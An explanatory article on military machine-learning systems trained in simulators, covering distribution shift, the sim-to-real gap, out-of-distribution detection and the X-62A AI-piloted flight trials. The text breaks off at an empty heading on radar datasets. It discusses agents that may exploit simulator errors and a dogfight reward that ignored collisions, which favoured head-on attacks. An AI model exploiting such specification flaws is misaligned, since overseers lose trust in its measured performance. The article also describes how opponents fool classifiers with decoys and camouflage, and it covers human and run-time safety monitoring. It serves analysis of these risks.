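# Military AI trained in simulation and the conditions it did not foresee: unknown radars, decoys and adapting opponents

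## Why the battlefield differs from the simulator

Armed forces use machine learning to recognise vehicles in images, identify radars by their signals, fly aircraft and propose tactics. Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from examples or practice, whereas older software followed rules written by programmers. The real equipment is often secret, scarce or not yet built, so much of the training for military tasks relies on simulators, programs that imitate the physics of flight, the echoes a radar would receive or an enemy's moves. In use, the system meets conditions that the simulator left out. Some come from weather and terrain, and others from an opponent who gains if the system fails.

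### Why armed forces train in simulation

Data on enemy equipment are the hardest to get. A developer who wants a classifier to recognise a foreign missile launcher can rarely photograph one from every side. In a 2024 overview of simulated training data for military AI, Kuijf, van de Sande and colleagues give the scarcity of historical and threat data as one reason to use simulation. The shortage is worse for imaging radar, because a vehicle's signature changes strongly with the viewing angle. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes collecting the necessary measured images as very expensive or even infeasible in defence. Combat yields little usable data either. UNIDIR, the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, notes that the harsh and hostile conditions of a war zone make it hard to collect data that represent it.

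Much of the data that forces do collect is also hard to use for training. *War Machine Learning* (Vasankari, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Turku, describes military data as both abundant and scarce. Sensors produce vast amounts of it, but much is secret, held on networks with no link to the internet, or lost after a single use. The recordings that survive often lack the judgement of the operator who interpreted them, which leaves developers without a reliable label to train on. Some of the data is deliberately kept in separate places so that an enemy who steals one part does not get the whole picture.

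Live trials could fill part of the gap, but they are dangerous. A policy (the learned rule that maps what a system observes to what it does) typically starts out bad and improves through failure, and a failing aircraft can kill its crew or people on the ground. Failure in a simulator harms no one. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) notes that modern simulators can also run thousands of robots in parallel, faster than real time, and repeat an experiment exactly. Some live trials are impractical. Smith (2018), in a briefing for the US Navy's aviation command, reported that a significant percentage of the operational tests planned for the F-35 fighter could not take place on open-air ranges. Pilots also cannot use some of the F-35's tactics on training ranges without the risk of revealing them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *JSE*. US forces built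 the Joint Simulation Environment for these purposes, but its models of enemy aircraft and missiles are based on intelligence, so its realism depends on how much the intelligence services know.

Few researchers have checked how well results from simulation carry over to the real world. A NATO research group that included Vasankari reviewed 20 papers on using reinforcement learning (trial-and-error learning with a numerical reward for success) to support defence decisions. In all 20, researchers trained their policies in simulation and did not validate them in the real world. The sample is small and covers only decision support, so it leaves out work such as the AI-piloted flights of the X-62A test aircraft.

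### Distribution shift

*Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study for the US Air Force, defines distributional shift as an appreciable difference between the data a system encounters after deployment and the data it was trained and tested on. Let X stand for an input, such as an image, and Y for its correct label, such as the type of vehicle in the image. The training examples come from a distribution P(X, Y), which gives the probability of each pairing of input and label. The pairs encountered in the field come from a distribution Q(X, Y), and distributional shift means that Q differs from P.

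Developers of most learning systems assume that the situations a system meets in use follow the same distribution, P, as its training data. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) call this the closed-world assumption in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*. If it holds, the error rate on examples held back from training is a fair estimate of the error rate in use. If the soldier instead faces a different distribution, Q, the test result is still correct for P but is not a reliable estimate of the error rate in the field.

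In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the relation between input and label does not (Q(X) ≠ P(X), but Q(Y | X) = P(Y | X)). An army that repaints its green trucks in sand colours produces covariate shift. The correct label for a picture of a sand-coloured truck was always "truck", but such pictures were rare or absent in training. The classifier can mislabel them because it learned the relation only for inputs like its training examples. If green paint happened to separate trucks from buildings in those examples, the classifier may have learned to rely on the paint.

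*Semantic shift* occurs when something appears that belongs to no class in the training data, such as a radar of a type that entered service after the data was finalized. For the new class, P(Y = new) is zero but Q(Y = new) is not. Every label on the classifier's list is wrong for this radar, so a classifier that must choose from the list will choose a wrong one. Yang and colleagues report that such systems often do so with high confidence. Training on more varied pictures of the known classes can help with a repainted truck, but to handle the unknown radar the system needs a way to decline to answer.

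*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats new kinds of objects and changes in appearance as independent types of shift. One object can therefore differ greatly from the training data in both ways, as a new launcher under an unfamiliar camouflage net would.

### Where the sim-to-real gap opens

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a system's performance in the simulator and in the real world. Aljalbout and colleagues write it as

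G(π) = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

where π is the policy and J is the total reward it can expect to collect, with later rewards counting for somewhat less than early ones. They keep this quantity apart from the difference between the two environments themselves, and the separation has practical consequences. No simulator is perfect, yet a policy that tolerates the simulator's faults can show a small gap. The reverse also happens. Reinforcement learning favours whatever raises the score, including moves that work only because of an error in the simulated physics, and a minor modelling mistake can then produce a large loss of performance outside.

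*From Abstraction to Reality* (Noorani, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) divides the gap between simulation and reality by the stage of the system where it arises: perception, planning or control. The paper describes TIAMAT, a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

In the perception stage, the system interprets its surroundings. Simulated sensors may not reproduce the full range of light and weather, and simulated objects tend to be whole and in plain view. Noorani and colleagues give the example of a robot that misidentifies a road sign because the sign's colour or shape varies. On a battlefield, a system might similarly misidentify a tank that is missing half its turret or covered by branches.

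Planning means choosing a course of action. Virtual scenarios are more predictable than real ones, which leads to overconfident decisions. A robot that finds excellent routes in simulation, for example, may struggle to find another when it meets a barrier that was not on its map. This is probably the widest of the three gaps for military systems, because their plans must anticipate so much human behaviour. Aljalbout and colleagues observe that simulators usually represent people as simplified agents with predefined movements and basic reactions, and that a policy may exploit false assumptions about them. In a combat simulator, these agents represent the enemy, and DSIAC, a US Defense Department information centre, says it is often impossible to model an adversary precisely.

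Control is the execution of the chosen action. Tyres slip, air is turbulent, and motors deliver less than the policy commanded. Aljalbout and colleagues describe an easily overlooked case in which a battery's voltage drops under heavy load and the motors lose torque. A controller trained in a simulator with no battery model does not allow for this loss. It occurs when the machine operates near its limits, as a vehicle under attack is likely to do.

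Errors also carry over from one stage to the next. A noisy detection leads to a bad route, which takes the vehicle onto ground where its controls respond differently.

Better simulators help, but *Tackling Sim-to-Real Mismatch Through Sampling-Based Disturbance Observers* (2026) notes that greater fidelity does not guarantee that the method that ranks best in simulation will also rank best on hardware. Training in a detailed simulator can also take months or years, according to DSIAC, while Noorani and colleagues consider an Air Force that plans its missions in a 24-hour window. TIAMAT takes the opposite approach, in which a system practices in many crude and varied simulators, from which it should learn what they have in common, and then adapts quickly on the spot. Noorani and colleagues present this as a hypothesis to test and report no results for it.

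### Randomising the simulator and flagging the unfamiliar

Domain randomisation is the most common way to prepare a policy for small differences between the simulator and the real world. Before each practice run, the software draws the simulator's settings ξ at random from a distribution p(ξ), and training maximises the policy's average reward over all the draws. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) separates visual randomisation, which varies lighting, textures and backgrounds, from dynamics randomisation, which varies masses, friction and contact forces. The range of settings must be wide enough to include real conditions. For example, a policy that copes with every friction coefficient from ice to dry asphalt can handle a real surface within that range, even if nobody measured its friction in advance.

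The survey *World Models* (2026) cites a proof that policies trained with domain randomisation can transfer to the real world without any real-world samples, provided that the randomised simulators cover the real conditions in a suitable sense. In a military setting, transfer depends mainly on meeting that condition. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that even versions that adjust the distribution of simulator parameters, p(ξ), automatically during training adapt only within the parameters that somebody selected for randomisation. Varying the paint on every known tank prepares a system for repainted tanks, but not for a launcher that nobody modelled or a tactic that nobody scripted. Noorani and colleagues similarly object that domain randomisation and related methods typically assume a small gap between simulation and reality to begin with.

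Some inputs will fall outside the training data. Out-of-distribution detection flags them so that the system can abstain or hand the decision to a person. It usually scores how familiar each input is and compares the score with a threshold. The score may be the classifier's own confidence, an estimate of how probable the input is under P, or the distance from the input to the nearest training examples. Open-set recognition builds the check into the classifier, which must sort the known classes correctly and also answer "none of the known classes" when that is true.

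A strict threshold produces so many warnings about ordinary trucks in unusual light that the operator may learn to ignore them, while a loose one lets new equipment pass as familiar. The check also measures resemblance to the training data, which is a greater weakness in war than in civilian uses such as warehouses, because good decoys are designed to resemble that data. An inflatable tank that reproduces a real tank's image closely enough will receive a high familiarity score, so the detector will not flag it.

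### Three sources of surprise

A system can face unfamiliar conditions because the simulator was wrong, because the world has changed since training, or because an opponent has deliberately created them. These three cases need different remedies, even though the inputs may look much the same.

Inaccuracy in a simulator is an engineering problem. The friction of a runway or the noise of a sensor has a true value that does not change in response to being measured, so each comparison with real data can bring the model closer to it.

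Training data become outdated as the world changes. Steier and colleagues studied this in two cybersecurity tasks, detecting network intrusions and detecting malicious software, and found that the recency of training data mattered as well as their quality. They recommend dividing a data set into segments to see how performance declines over time. The rate of decline can be used to estimate a shelf life, after which the system needs complete retraining. This estimate assumes that performance will keep declining at about the same rate as in the past. The malware example also shows that ordinary change overlaps with deliberate adaptation by opponents, since malicious software changes largely because its developers change it.

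Adversary adaptation is a change that an opponent makes in response to how a system behaves. Vasankari writes that an enemy may operate differently in peacetime, publish misleading doctrine or use different camouflage so that nobody can collect accurate training data. He also describes an old electronic warfare method that turns a system's own adjustments to the attacker's advantage. Before an air raid, jamming aircraft gradually raise the background noise. Surveillance radars respond by raising their detection thresholds, so the raiders come closer before anyone sees them. Kwik, in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, reserves the word "adversarial" for countermeasures designed specifically to exploit modern AI. The distinction is useful, though a camouflage net meant for human eyes can defeat a classifier too.

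An opponent who deliberately changes the system's inputs can push its error rate in the field far above the rate measured in testing. Let e(x) be the probability that the system errs on input x. The error rate in the field is the average of e(x), with each input weighted by how often it occurs under Q. Rain and worn bearings change those weights without regard to e(x), so they will produce some of the inputs on which the system tends to fail but not others. An opponent searches for the inputs on which e(x) is high and then supplies more of them. Suppose that a classifier fails on 1% of test images, and that those are the images that show vehicles with a tarpaulin over the rear deck. An enemy who discovers the pattern can put tarpaulins on all his vehicles and raise the error rate on them to nearly 100%.

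An opponent can exploit a weakness only if he finds it, by watching the system, capturing one or guessing, and can produce the input that triggers it without too much expense or effort. Some inputs that would fool a classifier are impossible to create on a moving vehicle. Retraining may also remove the weakness, and the opponent then has to find another. But while an exploitable weakness remains, average performance on the test range doesn't set an upper limit on losses in combat. In his UNIDIR study of the subject, Arthur Holland Michel goes further and calls the failures of autonomous systems inevitable and unforeseeable. That seems right about specific failures but too strong about general types, since any planner can foresee that an enemy will use paint, concealment and imitation, even if it is harder to predict which paint he will use.

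### An invented example: the changing mix

Even without a cunning opponent, a headline accuracy can decay while the system remains exactly as it was. The following numbers are invented. An open-set classifier is right about 95% of the vehicles whose types it knows. Shown a new type, it gives the correct answer, "unknown", 40% of the time and otherwise mistakes the vehicle for something familiar. If new types make up a share q of what it sees, its overall accuracy is

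0.95 × (1 − q) + 0.40 × q = 0.95 − 0.55q

In testing, new types are 2% of the traffic. A year into a war they are 30%.

| Per 1,000 vehicles | New types 2% | New types 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles of known types | 980 | 700 |
| Errors on known types | 49 | 35 |
| Vehicles of new types | 20 | 300 |
| Errors on new types | 12 | 180 |
| All errors | 61 | 215 |
| Overall accuracy | 93.9% | 78.5% |

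The classifier is unchanged and is as accurate on each kind of vehicle as it was in the test, but errors have more than tripled because the mix of vehicles has changed. New types account for a fifth of the mistakes in the first column and more than four fifths in the second. If the evaluator had published separate rates for familiar and new types, commanders could have calculated the second column in advance. The single figure of 93.9% hides the weakness almost completely because the test contained so few vehicles of new types.

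An opponent can make both terms of the formula worse. He can raise q until the classifier receives only new types and is right 40% of the time. Because that 40% is an average over many new types, he can also field the ones the classifier never flags.

### Four questions for each case

The cases that follow range from aircraft to board games, and the same four questions apply to all of them.

Anyone explaining what changed should name the difference between training or testing and use, say whether it was covariate or semantic shift where those terms fit, and trace it to the simulator, the world or an opponent.

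How did the system respond? It may have carried on correctly, failed with confidence, flagged the input, or handed control to someone else.

Accuracy does not determine whether a system's response stayed within the commander's intent, meaning the purpose and limits the commander set for the mission, which hold even when the details change. A drone that fails to recognise a vehicle and holds its fire may have done what its commander wanted, but a drone that follows a correctly recognised target into a neutral country has not.

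An operator with enough time and information to object could have noticed the unforeseen condition. An automatic check, such as an out-of-distribution detector, could also have caught it, as could a test before deployment that included it.

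## AI pilots on the X-62A test aircraft

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 fighter that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Its computers can make it handle like other aircraft, and since December 2022 machine-learning agents have also flown it. An agent here is a program that runs a trained policy and sends its commands to the controls. The agents learned in simulators, so the flights provide unusually direct evidence about the sim-to-real gap.

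### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The work began with DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest that ended in August 2020. Programs from eight teams fought each other at close range in simulated F-16s. The winner, from Heron Systems, then beat an experienced fighter pilot in a simulator. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes the runner-up, Lockheed Martin's entry, which beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course by five fights to none.

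An agent did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone ahead of the agent's nose. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

D = (3000 − d) / 2500

which gives 1 at 500 feet and 0.2 at 2,500 feet. An untrained agent almost never reaches such a position, so it would collect no reward and learn nothing. Lockheed's engineers therefore added smaller rewards for useful steps, such as getting behind the opponent, and penalties for flying too low.

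The engineers also divided the task, using hierarchical reinforcement learning. One policy learned to settle behind the opponent, where he could not shake off the pursuit. An aggressive shooting policy favored close shots, which do the most damage but leave the aircraft open to a counter-move. A more conservative one gave equal weight to shots at all distances and evaded more. The engineers then froze all three and trained a selector to choose among them ten times a second, while the chosen policy issued 50 commands a second. Freezing the policies made the selector's task easier, because the options it chose among did not change while it learned.

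The agent trained against copies of itself and 30 other opponents, and faced the difficult ones more often. This variety helped, but Pope and colleagues found that the performance of the lower-level policies still depended on the starting position and the particular opponent. Before the final, they tested the finished agent against three opponents of a kind they already knew about, chosen to resemble earlier versions of rival programs. In 100 fights against each, it won between 62 and 65 and lost between 15 and 26, and the rest were draws.

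At every step, the simulator also gave the agent the opponent's exact position, speed, attitude, rate of rotation and remaining "health". A real aircraft has to estimate the first four from radar, infrared sensors or the pilot's eyesight, and has no instrument for measuring an opponent's health. The contest therefore tested planning and control but not perception.

Under the rules, an aircraft lost if it took too much damage or dropped below 1,000 feet. Pope and colleagues list no penalty for a collision, and their agent's selector and both shooting policies trained without any reward for keeping a safe distance from the opponent. The agent often attacked head-on, which made sense under these rules but in real flight could cause a collision that kills both crews.

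The same team also found that tiny numerical differences could change who won a dogfight. When the engineers moved the agent to a computer with a different type of graphics processor, identical inputs produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million. They suspected a difference in rounding. Over thousands of steps, the discrepancies grew enough to turn some wins into losses and some losses into wins. The engineers responded by truncating the agent's inputs and commands to fewer decimal places. Reversals in both directions can leave the average score unchanged, so this was not necessarily a sim-to-real gap in the sense of lost performance. It does mean that no one should expect a real fight to follow its simulated version move by move. Pope and colleagues left domain randomisation and imperfect information for future work.

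### Air Combat Evolution

The trials prepared for DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE), which aimed to fly such agents on real aircraft. DARPA skipped a planned intermediate stage with smaller aircraft and went directly to the X-62A. In December 2022 four organisations, EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, each flew their own agents on it. The opponents and weapons were still simulated. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA did not say how large the differences were or which manoeuvres they affected.

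By September 2023 the team had made 21 flights and was ready for a human opponent in a real F-16. The pilots started with defensive manoeuvres, went on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those 21 flights. That is an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. The figure is a poor measure of the sim-to-real gap, because engineers can completely change a neural network's behaviour by retraining it, without editing any code, and some of the new lines probably added abilities instead of repairing faults. It does show that the September dogfights depended on ten months of correction on a real aircraft as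 well as on simulator training.

Changing the software this much also weakens the test record, because each flight is evidence about the version on board that day. If engineers rewrite thousands of lines afterwards, they have to show that the earlier results still apply. The new version may have been tested in fewer conditions than the list of past flights suggests.

The Pentagon did not announce who won. DefenseScoop asked whether the agents had beaten the human pilot, but had received no answer when it published *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, had said a few months earlier that AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". That structure favoured the agents in one respect. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025), the opposing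 aircraft supplied its own data, so an agent on the X-62A did not have to find it with sensors. The agents therefore had the same perfect information as in the simulated 2020 contest. Search, an Air Force test pilot, contrasts the fewer than 100 numbers describing the adversary with the megabits per second that real sensors can produce. He adds that the aircraft had not faced an uncooperative adversary or a contested environment, in which the enemy interferes with sensors and navigation.

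ACE placed more limits on the agents than the contest did. According to the Pentagon's account, quoted by DefenseScoop, the program trained and tested the agents on avoiding collisions, following the rules for combat training and keeping lines of fire clear. These requirements are part of a commander's intent, but a score based on damage does not measure them.

### The safety pilot

The X-62A carries safety pilots who can disconnect the agent at any time. Kohler reports that they never had to do so during the dogfights, but he does not say whether they had to on the other flights.

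The safety pilots probably had very little time to prevent a collision. If the published 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, as seems likely, the gap between the aircraft shrank by about 1,760 feet each second, so at 2,000 feet they were little more than a second apart. Kendall estimated that the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act. A safety pilot who was watching for a collision could therefore have intervened just in time, but only if he had decided beforehand what would make him act. The cautious order of the manoeuvres probably contributed as much to safety as the switch.

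A safety pilot is better placed to stop dangerous flying than poor tactics. He can check his instruments to see whether altitude, separation and load on the airframe are within limits, but a manoeuvre that would lose the fight can be safe to fly. He might notice the mistake, but in combat he would have little time to take over and do better. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said of such intervention that "you're going to lose". Kendall showed his confidence in the arrangement in May 2024, when he rode in the aircraft while an agent chased a crewed jet at over 550 miles per hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*).

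### Have Remy: training for missile evasion

In 2025 students at the Test Pilot School worked with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced development division, on agents that manoeuvre to escape an incoming missile. Lockheed made the project, Have Remy, public in February 2026. It aimed to test whether agents could apply what they had learned in simplified, randomised simulations when flying the X-62A.

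Aerospace America, the magazine of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, gives the fullest account. Lockheed developed dozens of agents and ran them through varied missile scenarios in simple simulators, a form of domain randomisation. The best agents moved on to a medium-fidelity simulation and then to a high-fidelity one. At the last stage, the students sat in a simulator cockpit and watched the agents perform the manoeuvres planned for the aircraft.

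Simple simulations take little computing power to run. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes billions of simulated missions, with training completed in hours. Promoting agents through better simulators removes those that owe their scores to an error in the simple one, unless the better simulators share that error. For example, if every simulator models the missile in the same wrong way, an agent that exploits the error will pass them all.

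The X-62A carried at least five agents over about half a dozen flights in the autumn of 2025. The crew loaded the agents onto a tablet, connected it to the aircraft and took off manually. In the air, they chose an agent and a scenario and pressed a button to give the agent control. The agent then tried to evade a simulated missile. The crew took back control when the agent had dodged the missile, the missile had hit, or the aircraft exceeded a safety limit. They could then set up another run with the same agent or a different one.

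Lockheed reports over 100 test points, which are separate runs or measurements under specified conditions. At least five agents shared them, so each had roughly 20 on average, and fewer in any one scenario. Neither Lockheed nor Aerospace America reports how many runs ended because of a safety limit. When the crew stops a run early, the test doesn't show what the agent would have done next.

### Correcting agents between flights

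Lockheed calls its method "fly-fix-fly". After a flight, engineers recreated the agent's behaviour in simulation, looked for the cause of any problem, changed the agent and tested the new version, all within hours. They could then load it onto the aircraft. By comparison, Search writes that teams in ACE could take years to train their agents, although one Air Force and MIT team did so in six months.

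Reproducing a fault in simulation is the important step because it lets engineers study the fault thousands of times without flying and makes the simulator more accurate. This works well for faults that stay the same from day to day, such as a sluggish response to a control input. But an opponent may not cause the same fault twice, and the first aircraft to meet a new missile flies with an agent that has not been corrected for it.

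It is not clear how much the engineers corrected the agents. The Aviationist, an aviation news site, remarked that Lockheed's announcement does not make clear whether the flights formed a repeated cycle of testing and retraining or a single pass from simulator to aircraft. If the agents flew well only after several corrections, the results would be evidence for the training method and the corrections together, rather than for the method alone.

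The students also tested monitoring algorithms, which measure how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. Such a monitor could warn a crew that the aircraft is handling in ways the agent did not train for. It would be little help in detecting an error that occurs in both simulation and flight.

### A left turn with negative g

Most of the aircraft's missile evasions looked familiar to Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project. He told Aerospace America that it would typically roll upside down and pull, or weave from side to side, but that it also made some manoeuvres he would not recognise as traditional missile evasion.

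James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, remembered one unusual left turn. A pilot normally turns left by banking left and pulling back on the stick, so that the wings' lift points into the turn and the crew are pressed into their seats. The AI agent banked right and pushed the stick forward. The aircraft still went left, but the force on the crew reversed and they floated out of their seats. The manoeuvre then became a dive.

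Whether this was a failure of transfer depends on what the agent had done in simulation. If it had made the same push there, the aircraft reproduced the learned behaviour and the test succeeded, however strange the manoeuvre felt. If it had turned conventionally in the simulator and pushed only in the air, the manoeuvre was a symptom of the sim-to-real gap. It is unclear from Wang's account which happened, and he does not say whether the missile missed.

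The manoeuvre may have been a good one. People tolerate negative g badly, so pilots have reason to avoid it even if it helps against missiles. An agent that learns by trial and error will explore what pilots neglect, and on an uncrewed aircraft human tolerance would not matter. But the agent may also have been exploiting a fault in the simulator. If the simulated missile were slow to follow a target that pushes away from it, an agent would learn to push, and the manoeuvre would look just as inventive to a pilot in the cockpit.

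Novelty alone therefore seems a poor reason to call an action a failure. The action fails if it doesn't defeat the missile, or if it breaks a limit that the commander set or would obviously have wanted, for instance by diving through the altitude of a friendly aircraft. But unfamiliar behaviour makes the safety pilot's job harder even when it works, because his best clue to a malfunction is a departure from normal evasion. For the first second or two, he can't tell a clever exception from a malfunction.

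### What "robust transfer" covers

Lockheed Martin says the flights demonstrated "robust sim-to-real transfer of the autonomous missile‑evasion capability". Wang, Wu and Matthew Beard, a Lockheed manager, made a more limited claim. They told Aerospace America that the agents had managed the step from simulation to real flight. The project was not about whether the agents escaped every missile, they said, and in some scenarios escape was impossible.

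The difference between the two claims becomes clearer if the performance of an agent depends on both the aircraft and the missile. Let J(a, m) be its expected score with aircraft dynamics a and missile m. The loss between training and combat then has two parts:

J(a_sim, m_sim) − J(a_real, m_real) = [ J(a_sim, m_sim) − J(a_real, m_sim) ] + [ J(a_real, m_sim) − J(a_real, m_real) ]

The first bracket is the loss from replacing the simulated aircraft with a real one, which the Have Remy project tested. The second is the loss from replacing the simulated missile with a real one, which no flight in the project could measure.

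In a hypothetical example, an agent escapes 80% of missiles in the simulator, 78% when it flies the real aircraft against simulated missiles, and 50% against real missiles that turn more tightly than the simulated ones. Testers could truthfully describe the transfer to the real aircraft as robust, because the escape rate fell by only 2 percentage points, but the agent would be much less useful in war than its simulator score suggests.

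Neither Lockheed nor the Air Force published Have Remy's evasion rates in the simulator or in flight, so outsiders cannot tell how much performance, if any, was lost between the two. Outsiders can rely only on the judgement of the people who took part. The participants were well placed to see whether the aircraft flew as expected, and Wu's description of mostly expected behaviour supports their judgement. However, they were not independent, because Lockheed built the agents and the students helped to develop them.

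The F-16's flight control computer is also a reason to expect the first loss to be small. The aircraft is unstable without this computer, which turns movements of the stick into movements of the control surfaces. Search reports that the agents in ACE controlled the stick, rudder and throttle, as a pilot would. If the Have Remy agents worked in the same way, a well-understood computer handled the part of the physics that is fastest and least tolerant of error. That design is sensible, though it makes the achievement somewhat less surprising.

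Real missile evasion also includes tasks that these trials apparently left out. The Aviationist lists flares, chaff (clouds of metallic strips that confuse radar) and jamming. The aircraft also has to detect the missile first. An agent that receives a simulated missile's position has no chance to detect it late or mistake a false alarm for an attack.

### Have Heat: a live sensor

In the Have Heat tests in April 2026, the X-62A's AI agent used data from an onboard sensor, Lockheed Martin's Legion Pod, which finds aircraft by their heat. The pod tracked a T-38 jet trainer, and the agent steered the X-62A into position to intercept it. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights.

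New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that earlier flights relied on simulated inputs because engineers try to isolate one problem at a time, and real sensor data are noisy, ambiguous and incomplete. An infrared sensor can lose a target that stands out too little against the sky, as Search notes, and an agent that has always been given its opponent's exact position has never had to cope with such a gap. Have Heat therefore tested how an agent handles real sensor data, which neither AlphaDogfight nor Have Remy had done.

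| Trial | Aircraft | Opponent or threat | Where the agent's information came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | Simulated | Simulated F-16 | Simulator, exact |
| ACE, December 2022 | Real | Simulated aircraft | Simulation |
| ACE, September 2023 | Real | Real F-16 | Data supplied by the opponent |
| Have Remy, 2025 | Real | Simulated missile | Simulation |
| Have Heat, April 2026 | Real | Real T-38 | Infrared sensor on the X-62A |

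The tests replaced simulated components with real ones one at a time, but they did not become harder in every respect. Have Heat used a real target and a real sensor, but an intercept is easier than a dogfight or an escape from a missile. The pod also did the tracking, so the agent seems to have received a processed track rather than a raw infrared image. Lockheed does not say how many attempts failed or were abandoned, for comparison with the 27 intercepts. None of the published accounts mentions flares or any other effort by the T-38 to mislead the sensor, so the tests appear to cover sensor noise but not deception.

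Kohler writes in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that a parallel series, Have Holidays, included an agent from an outside developer and "enhanced safety rules" that stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking operating limits set by its users. Enforcing such limits is the job of a run-time monitor, which has an advantage over the safety pilot's judgement because it can enforce an altitude or a boundary without having to determine why the agent is about to cross it. The Air Force has not said how often the rules took effect.

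The next upgrade will give the X-62A a radar. According to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026), the Air Force originally requested agents that could control the radar directly, including in experimental modes that a human could not use. An agent would then decide where to look, and it could lose an opponent by looking in the wrong place, an error it could not have made in any earlier test.

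### VENOM and Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements

The X-62A is a single, heavily modified aircraft. VENOM, a joint Air Force and DARPA programme, converts ordinary F-16s so that agents can also fly them. DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026) reports that the modified aircraft first flew in June 2026 and first flew under an agent's control in July, at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A pilot monitors the agent from the cockpit and can switch between human and AI control. DARPA (2026) emphasises that the conversion leaves the jet's core software unchanged. The programme has so far produced a working test fleet, but DARPA's announcement gives no measure of how well the agent flew.

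DARPA wants the fleet for its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, the successor to ACE, which dealt with one aircraft against one opponent in plain view. AIR is about several aircraft fighting together beyond visual range, and Search lists incomplete information and conditions that drift over time among the problems it will study. At such distances an agent has to act on radar contacts and warnings that may be wrong, jammed or missing. James Valpiani, who managed the programme until July 2026, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform in the confusion of war and how far to trust it.

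Part of AIR aims to improve the simulators. According to HSToday, a security news site, the program is looking for fast models that represent their own uncertainty and become more accurate as data arrive. Design Development Today's *BAE Systems Lands $4M DARPA Contract for Tactical Autonomy Program* reports that BAE Systems won a contract to build such models with machine learning for existing sensors, electronic warfare systems and weapons. This work addresses the second bracket in the equation above, the difference between simulated and real threats. A model that includes its own uncertainty could train an agent against a range of possible missiles instead of one best guess. The model still has to start from data, though, and an enemy weapon that differs enough from existing ones may fall outside that range.

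A programme contract with the research company STR runs to 2028, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *STR moves forward on DARPA AIR job to develop artificial intelligence* (2025). The current programme manager, Patrick Highland, told Shephard in *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US* that tests will progress from single aircraft to groups. The agents are then due to move to an uncrewed combat aircraft.

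Shield AI, one of the companies from ACE, says its software has already let several uncrewed aircraft fly in formation and carry out joint tactics beyond visual range, and in a separate test follow directions from an F-22 pilot (Defense Daily, *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*). The company is the only source for these claims. The aircraft have no cockpit, so people must stop an agent over a radio link, which an enemy can jam, or rely on limits programmed before take-off.

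## Recognising vehicles in radar images after training on simulated ones

On most of its flights, the X-62A's agent received the other aircraft's position as numbers. A recognition system has to work out from sensor data what is there. Radar images of vehicles are well suited to measuring the sim-to-real gap in this task because researchers have published both real and simulated images of the same military vehicles. Anyone can train a classifier on the simulated images and count its errors on the real ones.

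### Synthetic aperture radar

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes images with radio waves. An aircraft or satellite transmits pulses as it moves, and a computer combines the echoes collected along its path into an image as sharp as a much larger antenna would give. The delay of an echo gives the distance to the surface that reflected it. The Doppler shift, a change in frequency caused by the radar's motion, gives the surface's position along the flight path. SAR works at night and through cloud. Vehicles tend to stand out in the images because metal reflects radio waves strongly.

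A SAR image of a vehicle looks little like a photograph of one. Much of it is a pattern of bright points, many of which come from corners where flat surfaces meet at right angles and reflect the wave straight back to the radar. When the vehicle turns, some of these corners stop facing the radar and others begin to. Even small changes in viewing angle can change the strongest reflections, according to Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, a survey from China's National University of Defense Technology.

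Fitted equipment changes the pattern too. The radar in the experiments below has a wavelength of about 3 centimetres, so an open hatch or a missing fuel barrel is large enough to add or remove a reflection. The ground also matters because some waves bounce between the vehicle and the soil before they return, an effect engineers call coupling. Smooth ground acts somewhat like a mirror and reflects strongly in particular directions, while rough ground scatters the waves in many directions. The same tank therefore gives different images on tarmac and on a ploughed field. These are all covariate shifts, because the images change but the correct label is still "tank".

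### MSTAR and SAMPLE

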